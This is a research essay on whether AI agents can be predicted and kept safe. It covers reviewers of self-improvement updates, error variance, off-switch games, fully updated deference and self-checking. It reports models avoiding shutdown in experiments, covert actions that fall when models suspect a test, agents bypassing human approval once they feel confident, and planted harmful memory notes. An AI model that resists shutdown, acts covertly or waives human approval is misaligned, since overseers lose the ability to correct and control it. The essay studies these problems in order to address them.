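Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting the class of programs can't help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent system would use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But a system that can run any program won't necessarily run every program, and designers can choose a structure that is easier to analyse. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI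 model is aligned, but point out that people could build provably aligned systems out of provably aligned operations. They also want designers to guarantee that an AI always stops. Nobody has yet shown how to build anything like a modern language model this way.

Alfonseca and colleagues' comparison with "busy beavers" shows how much people can learn about particular programs. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best program found with five states, or internal settings, ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had not settled whether about 40 others ever stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that this program was the five-state busy beaver.

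Real agents also run under limits. If a run can last at most a million steps, a checker can simulate it and see what happens, so the question is decidable. In practice, though, there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how time limits make a difference. It considers an automatic reviewer that must accept every update that improves an agent and reject all others. An update can defeat the reviewer by running it on the update itself, then performing badly if the verdict is to accept and well if the verdict is to reject. Adding randomness to the reviewer does not remove the problem. Hiding the reviewer's code makes such an update harder to write, but one still exists.

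This trick stops working when there is a time limit. The reviewer simulates each update for up to the full time allowed, so running the reviewer takes longer than the limit. An update that runs the reviewer therefore times out and scores zero. The reviewer can then give correct verdicts about a finite list of updates, as long as they concern only what happens within the limit.

But forecasts that stop at a time limit can mislead people about what happens after it. In an example based on Moser and colleagues, an agent can solve all ten of its tasks but scores 0 because it takes longer than the test allows. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, each correctly approved by a reviewer, it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks, down from ten. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit. This matters especially for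 agents that decide how long to think, because an hour-long test can't show what they would do in the second hour.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Randomness and Vingean uncertainty are separate reasons an agent can be hard to predict, and running the agent repeatedly measures only the randomness. A chess program with fixed settings may choose the same move every time it is given the same position, even though nobody could have predicted that move. A language model may give a different answer each time it is given the same question, even if people could understand every answer.

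Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this randomness in four kinds of model: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each one. They split the models' errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

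$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

On the software tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If an agent's code passes a test in a fraction *p* of attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of *p*.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Best forecast of the next attempt |
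|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% | Fail (right 90% of the time) |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | Either (right 50% of the time) |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | Pass (right 90% of the time) |

An agent with high incoherence can therefore still be easy to predict. An agent that passes 90 percent of the time is as predictable as one that passes 10 percent of the time, but its incoherence is nine times as high. Over a set of equally weighted tests, incoherence is the chance that the agent would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again, so retrying is more likely to work when incoherence is high.

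Across all these tasks, the models' errors were more random when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at their median length. The errors in the longer attempts were substantially more random, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

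The pattern also appeared in open-ended safety questions, which have no agreed right answer. The researchers measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied and found more variation when the model had reasoned for longer. Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time they asked it about being disconnected, so they would have learned very little about how it usually responds by asking only once.

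Model size had a less regular effect. Qwen3 models made fewer errors as they got larger, up to 32 billion parameters. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

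Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited, because the tasks mostly had clear right answers and the models were not trained to want something else. The researchers expect bias, meaning consistent errors, to dominate if developers train capable models on a badly specified goal. For example, an agent rewarded for pleasing a faulty grader might become very consistent at pleasing it. The models also date from the first half of 2025, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that work for days.

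### Does more reasoning make agents easier to predict?

More reasoning could make an agent easier to predict if different attempts correct their mistakes and converge on the same good answer. It could also make the agent harder to predict if small differences early in its reasoning grow. A simple model includes both possibilities. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be how far an attempt has drifted from the typical course after *t* steps, with each step adding a random error whose standard deviation is 1:

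$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\text{random error}$$

Each step multiplies the existing drift by *a*. If the agent removes a tenth of the drift at each step, *a* is 0.9 and the spread between attempts settles at about 2.3, however long they last. If the agent corrects nothing, *a* is 1 and the spread reaches 10 after 100 steps. If each step makes the existing drift 5 percent larger, *a* is 1.05 and the spread reaches about 410 after 100 steps. So whether more steps make the agent less predictable depends on how well it corrects itself.

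The evidence from Hägele and colleagues seems to support both possibilities. Errors were more random in attempts that happened to run longer. But when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget on science questions, accuracy rose, and the errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4.

I think these results are consistent if a long attempt is often a sign of trouble rather than its cause. A model that has made a mistake may reason for longer as it tries to recover. The budget experiment is better evidence about the effect of reasoning because the researchers changed the budget deliberately. It modestly supports convergence, at least for questions a model can answer without acting in the world.

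Combining several attempts reduces randomness more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging four answers cut it to about a quarter, but the bias stayed the same.

This makes an agent more predictable, but not necessarily better. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of five independent attempts is right 84 percent of the time. If each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. In both cases the vote is easier to predict than a single attempt, but in the second it is also wrong more often.

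Convergence makes exact actions predictable only when there are few good ones. Better reasoning should lead most attempts at a sum to the same number, but several attempts at a program could all pass the tests with different code. A forecaster could then be confident that the agent's program would pass, yet be unable to predict its code.

Errors are harder to correct once an agent starts acting. It can abandon a bad line of reasoning, but it usually can't take back an email or restore a customer's trust. A harness can compare several plans before the agent sends anything and let it retry inside a test environment. In a long job with many irreversible steps, though, each step builds on the results of earlier ones, so forecasts should become less certain as the job goes on. An unusually long run is a further reason for doubt. When one occurs, a harness could save the agent's work and ask a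 person to review it before the next irreversible step.

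## Does control over thinking make agents safer?

An agent that controls its own thinking can think hardest where a mistake would do the most harm. It can also notice when it doesn't know what people want and leave the decision to them, or review its reasoning and catch an error. These abilities could make it safer, but they also give it more influence over when a rule applies and whose judgment counts.

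### Thinking harder when more is at stake

Robot designers had to deal with this early, because a robot's surroundings keep changing while it thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a drone that must either use power to hold its position while it plans or drift. In 2022, Justin Svegliato and colleagues proposed running separate safety processes alongside the robot's main task. Each process monitors one kind of hazard, and an arbiter weighs the severity of the hazards against the interruption to the task. They tested this design on a simulated planetary rover. *Meta-reasoning Using Attention Maps and Its Applications in Cloud Robotics* (2025) still describes the practical use of metareasoning in robotics as limited.

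Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply a similar idea to moral decisions. Contractualism is the view that the right action is one that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of thought, so people mostly follow simple rules, such as not touching other people's property. The proposal is that an AI agent should do the same, and simulate a negotiation only when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. The agent picks the method *m* that gives

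$$\max_{m}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\Big]$$

Here *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement the method produces, Δ*u<sub>i</sub>* is how much person *i* gains compared with no agreement, and *C* is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains instead of adding them favours arrangements that benefit everybody.

Suppose that following a rule gives two people a gain of 2 each, for a product of 4. In an unusual case, a simulated negotiation would produce an arrangement with gains of 3 and 4, for a product of 12. In an ordinary case, it would lead back to the rule. If the effort of simulating the negotiation is equivalent to subtracting 2 from the product, the agent should do it whenever the chance that the case is unusual exceeds 25 percent.

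That threshold depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Measuring one person's gains on a scale with twice as many points doubles both products, so the threshold falls to 12.5 percent. The units affect how often the agent thinks, but not which arrangement has the highest product. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible formalization and did not use it to control the models in their experiment.

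Instead, they gave written instructions to four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) and tested them on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't contact. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule.

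| Instruction | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Just give a judgment | Fairly good, but lower than on easy cases | Very few |
| Find the rule and apply it | Low | Few |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between the rule and a negotiation | Between the last two | More on hard cases than on easy ones |

Asking a model to choose its method saved tokens on easy cases and kept much of the accuracy on hard ones. The benefit was largest for o4-mini, the smallest model.

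But this is weak evidence that such an agent would be safer. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the agreement a negotiation should reach, which favours the instruction to negotiate. The hard cases also reward breaking rules. A safety test would need cases that look unusual but still call for following the rule, because an agent that wants the file could easily imagine that the owner consents. The agent also has to notice that a case deserves more thought. Models in the exam experiments mostly ignored point values, so an agent may not notice unless somebody tells it to look.

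OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Levine and colleagues write that such reasoning makes models more helpful and less harmful but uses more computation. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used the method to train models against covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

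### Why an uncertain agent would accept being switched off

Instrumental convergence gives most agents a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) looks for conditions under which an agent would leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the agent wants whatever a person wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

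Suppose an agent is about to accept a supplier's offer on behalf of a shop owner. The deal is worth 10 if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is 70 percent confident that she wants the deal. Accepting now is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the agent waits and the owner always decides correctly, the outcome is worth 10 in 70 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 7. Waiting is worth 6 more than accepting now.

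In general, if *U* is the action's value to the person and the person decides correctly, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

The first term is the gain over switching off and the second is the gain over acting. In the example they are 7 and 6. Neither can be negative, so a rational person's decision never makes the agent worse off by its own standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the theorem about free information uses the same reasoning. The off switch benefits the agent because the owner's use of it reveals what she wants. If the switch triggered at random, waiting would reveal nothing and would never beat the better of the other two options.

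But people make mistakes, and the more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate. The table assumes the owner is equally likely to choose wrongly whether or not the deal is good.

| Agent's confidence that she wants the deal | Value of acting now | Gain from waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the agent bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 18% |
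| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent is sometimes right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Developers can't make an agent safe just by making it very uncertain, because it then couldn't choose useful actions to propose. They need its uncertainty to match how much it knows.

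### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files, which works on only one of two operating systems, an old one or a new one. The assistant knows which system the code works on, and the user knows which system her computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and switching the assistant off is worth 0.

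| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. She should then allow the action only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code. With this strategy, the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user even though both want the same thing.

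If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. Good reporting can therefore give an agent a reason to defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial fixes can have the opposite effect: when the person is given more information, or the agent less, the best plan sometimes has the agent defer less. An agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

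All these results assume that the agent loses nothing by waiting. At 99 percent confidence, the agent in the shop example gains only 0.2 from waiting, so any penalty for delay above 0.2 would lead it to act without the owner's approval.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. An agent that defers because it is uncertain will lose that reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

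The shop agent could read the owner's old emails instead of waiting for her to decide. Suppose reading them reduces the payoff by 0.5, and the agent expects them to settle whether she wants the deal. Its expected payoff is then 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. If the owner makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 5.7, so the agent will read the emails and act without her.

If the emails settle the question, the owner benefits as well. But if the agent misreads them, and half the time mistakes a deal she doesn't want for one she does, the true average is 3.5, although the agent still expects 6.5. The owner would then have been better off if the agent had waited, but the agent cannot discover this from its own calculation.

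*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is sure people want paperclips but doesn't know which colour. It will ask them about the colour. Once it knows, their protests about the paperclips give it no reason to stop, because it never considered that they might not want any. An AI that expects to reach this point also has a reason to avoid being switched off beforehand, so that it can finish learning and act.

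In replies included in the essay, Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, objects that the example gives the AI complete certainty in something false, which a well-designed AI should never have. He argues that an AI can correct itself if it starts by giving every serious possibility some probability. If it ends up only 0.1 percent wrong about what people value, people would probably still be far better off with its help than on their own. Russell also argues that as long as the AI is uncertain, it will ask permission before doing anything that might cause harm, including continuing to observe people when they want it to stop.

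Yudkowsky answers that an AI doesn't need to be certain before it stops learning. It will stop when more evidence is no longer worth the time and effort of getting it, which is the ordinary stopping rule from metareasoning. He expects any learning rule that people know how to write down to end up far from human values. An AI with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but it would still resist correction if the rule were slightly wrong.

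The disagreement is mostly about whether an agent could become permanently wrong about what people want. If it couldn't, its growing confidence would be justified. But people want an off switch largely in case they made a mistake in designing the agent, and the same mistake could make it misread their objections. Uncertainty about what people want should therefore help most while the agent is still learning, and can't be the only safeguard once it thinks it has finished.

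The argument can also fail in simpler ways. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

### Is a stop order enough evidence?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down can change even a confident agent's mind, because it signals that something may be badly wrong. Suppose the shop agent is 99 percent confident that the owner wants the deal, and she tells it to stop. If she makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, the agent's confidence should fall to about 92 percent. Accepting the offer would still have an expected value of 7.5, so an agent that follows the calculation will ignore her. But if she also explains that a bad deal would cost her 200 rather than 20, the expected value falls to −7.5 and the agent will stop.

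This suggests that people should give reasons when they tell an agent to stop, especially when a lot is at stake. It also shows that the agent obeys only if the reasons are good enough by its own calculation. Thorstad expects an agent that cares about people's preferences to value obeying the request for its own sake, and so to stop even when it calculates that continuing is better.

Experiments with language models fit part of this. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Without instructions to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided it in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the instructions told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers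 later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by giving a reason for the shutdown. A model that simply follows its clearest instruction would behave the same way, so these results don't show that the models treated the request as evidence about what people wanted.

In another approach, the agent accepts shutdown for a reason that learning can't remove. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about its goal. His agent prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It tries to do well however long it runs, but has no preference about running longer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences like these with uncertainty about what people want.

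Thorstad describes a test in which simple agents trained this way collected coins on a grid. They did nearly as well as possible for each length of game, and chose about equally between long and short games. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. Even if the long game offered a thousand extra coins, the agent would still choose the short one about half the time. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training.

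### Catching one's own mistakes

An agent can also use control over its thinking to check itself. Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, argues that language models lack many of the habits people use to manage their thinking. These include pausing during a long problem to ask what to consider next, and making the best case against a conclusion one wants to accept. People write down their conclusions far more often than they describe these habits, so models have had fewer chances to learn the habits from text.

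Herd's main evidence is a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared the reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent much more of their effort thinking about their own thinking than the models did. Models often rechecked claims they had already verified, and they used a narrower range of strategies on loosely structured problems, where a wider range would have helped. The models seemed to have many of the right skills but didn't use them when needed. Other research that Herd cites found signals inside models that indicate whether an answer is correct, though the models make little use of them.

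He expects better habits to make a model's behaviour more consistent with its values. For example, a programming agent about to cheat on its tests might notice that this goes against nearly everything its developers have taught it. An agent with lasting memory that is about to save a new goal marked "high priority" might stop to ask whether it endorses that goal.

Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. Fifteen are careless slips, and five follow from a misunderstanding of its goal. A self-check that catches 80 percent of the slips leaves three, but it may catch none of the other five because it relies on the same misunderstanding. Harmful actions would then fall from 20 to 8, and the misunderstanding would cause most of those that remain. Herd accepts this limit and says that better metacognition would make a misaligned system more consistently misaligned. Better metacognition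 might also hide the misalignment, and would make AI systems more capable in general.

Reflection can also change the goal itself. Herd has warned separately that an agent that reasons about its goals may reinterpret them. For example, an agent told to get approval before each purchase might ask what the approval is for. If it decides that approval is meant to prevent mistakes, and it is sure that a purchase isn't a mistake, it may conclude that it doesn't need approval. It would be treating approval the way Levine and colleagues treat rules, as a shortcut to a judgment that it can sometimes make directly. Treating rules this way helps an agent apply a badly worded rule sensibly, but it can lead the agent to set aside a rule that people wrote because they didn't trust its judgment.

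### What developers can adjust

Developers can penalize long reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues found that this saves tokens, but their experiment measured length and accuracy rather than safety. A flat penalty per token may train the model to stop making useful checks. At 0.0001 per token, a 500-token check reduces the reward by 0.05. If the check prevents harm 1 percent of the time, it is worth making only if the training score counts that harm as a loss of at least 5. If the score treats harm as an ordinary failed task, a loss of 1, the model will learn to skip the check.

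Developers could exempt safety reasoning from the penalty, although a model might then do its ordinary reasoning in the exempt part. They could also raise the score for avoiding serious harm. Levine and colleagues propose training agents to choose their method of moral reasoning, with a reward based on both accuracy and the resources used, but they have not tested this.

There is more evidence on required checks, but it is mixed. When Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that had helped most on a type of problem, some improved substantially, but the prompts reduced performance almost as often as they improved it. Training seems to work better than prompting. Double-Checker, a 2025 study that Herd also cites, found that models often repeated the same error when they criticised their own work. A modest amount of training in writing useful criticism, combined with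 repeated revision, led to large gains on difficult mathematics problems.

A separate checker may do better still, as Meta's controller did on olympiad proofs. But these results come from problems with clear right answers, and it is harder to check whether an agent has understood its goal. For actions that can't be undone, it is safer if the harness requires a person's approval that the agent can't waive.

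Limits on persistent notes have the weakest support. Herd suggests that an agent with good metacognition would resist changes to its memory that it doesn't endorse, but he offers an argument rather than an experiment. The case for making notes expire is mostly arithmetic. Suppose one run in 500 saves a harmful note, such as advice to skip the payment tests. If notes last forever, the chance that memory contains at least one harmful note after 500 runs is 63 percent. If they expire after ten runs, the chance at any time is about 2 percent.

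Expiry also removes useful notes. The website agent's publishing script was worth writing only if it would be used at least thirteen times, so an agent whose saved work disappeared after ten runs would have no reason to write it. Developers could instead let a note last longer once a person had approved it. To test this, they could plant the same harmful note in several copies of an agent, give each copy a different rule for keeping notes, and count how many later runs skip the payment tests.
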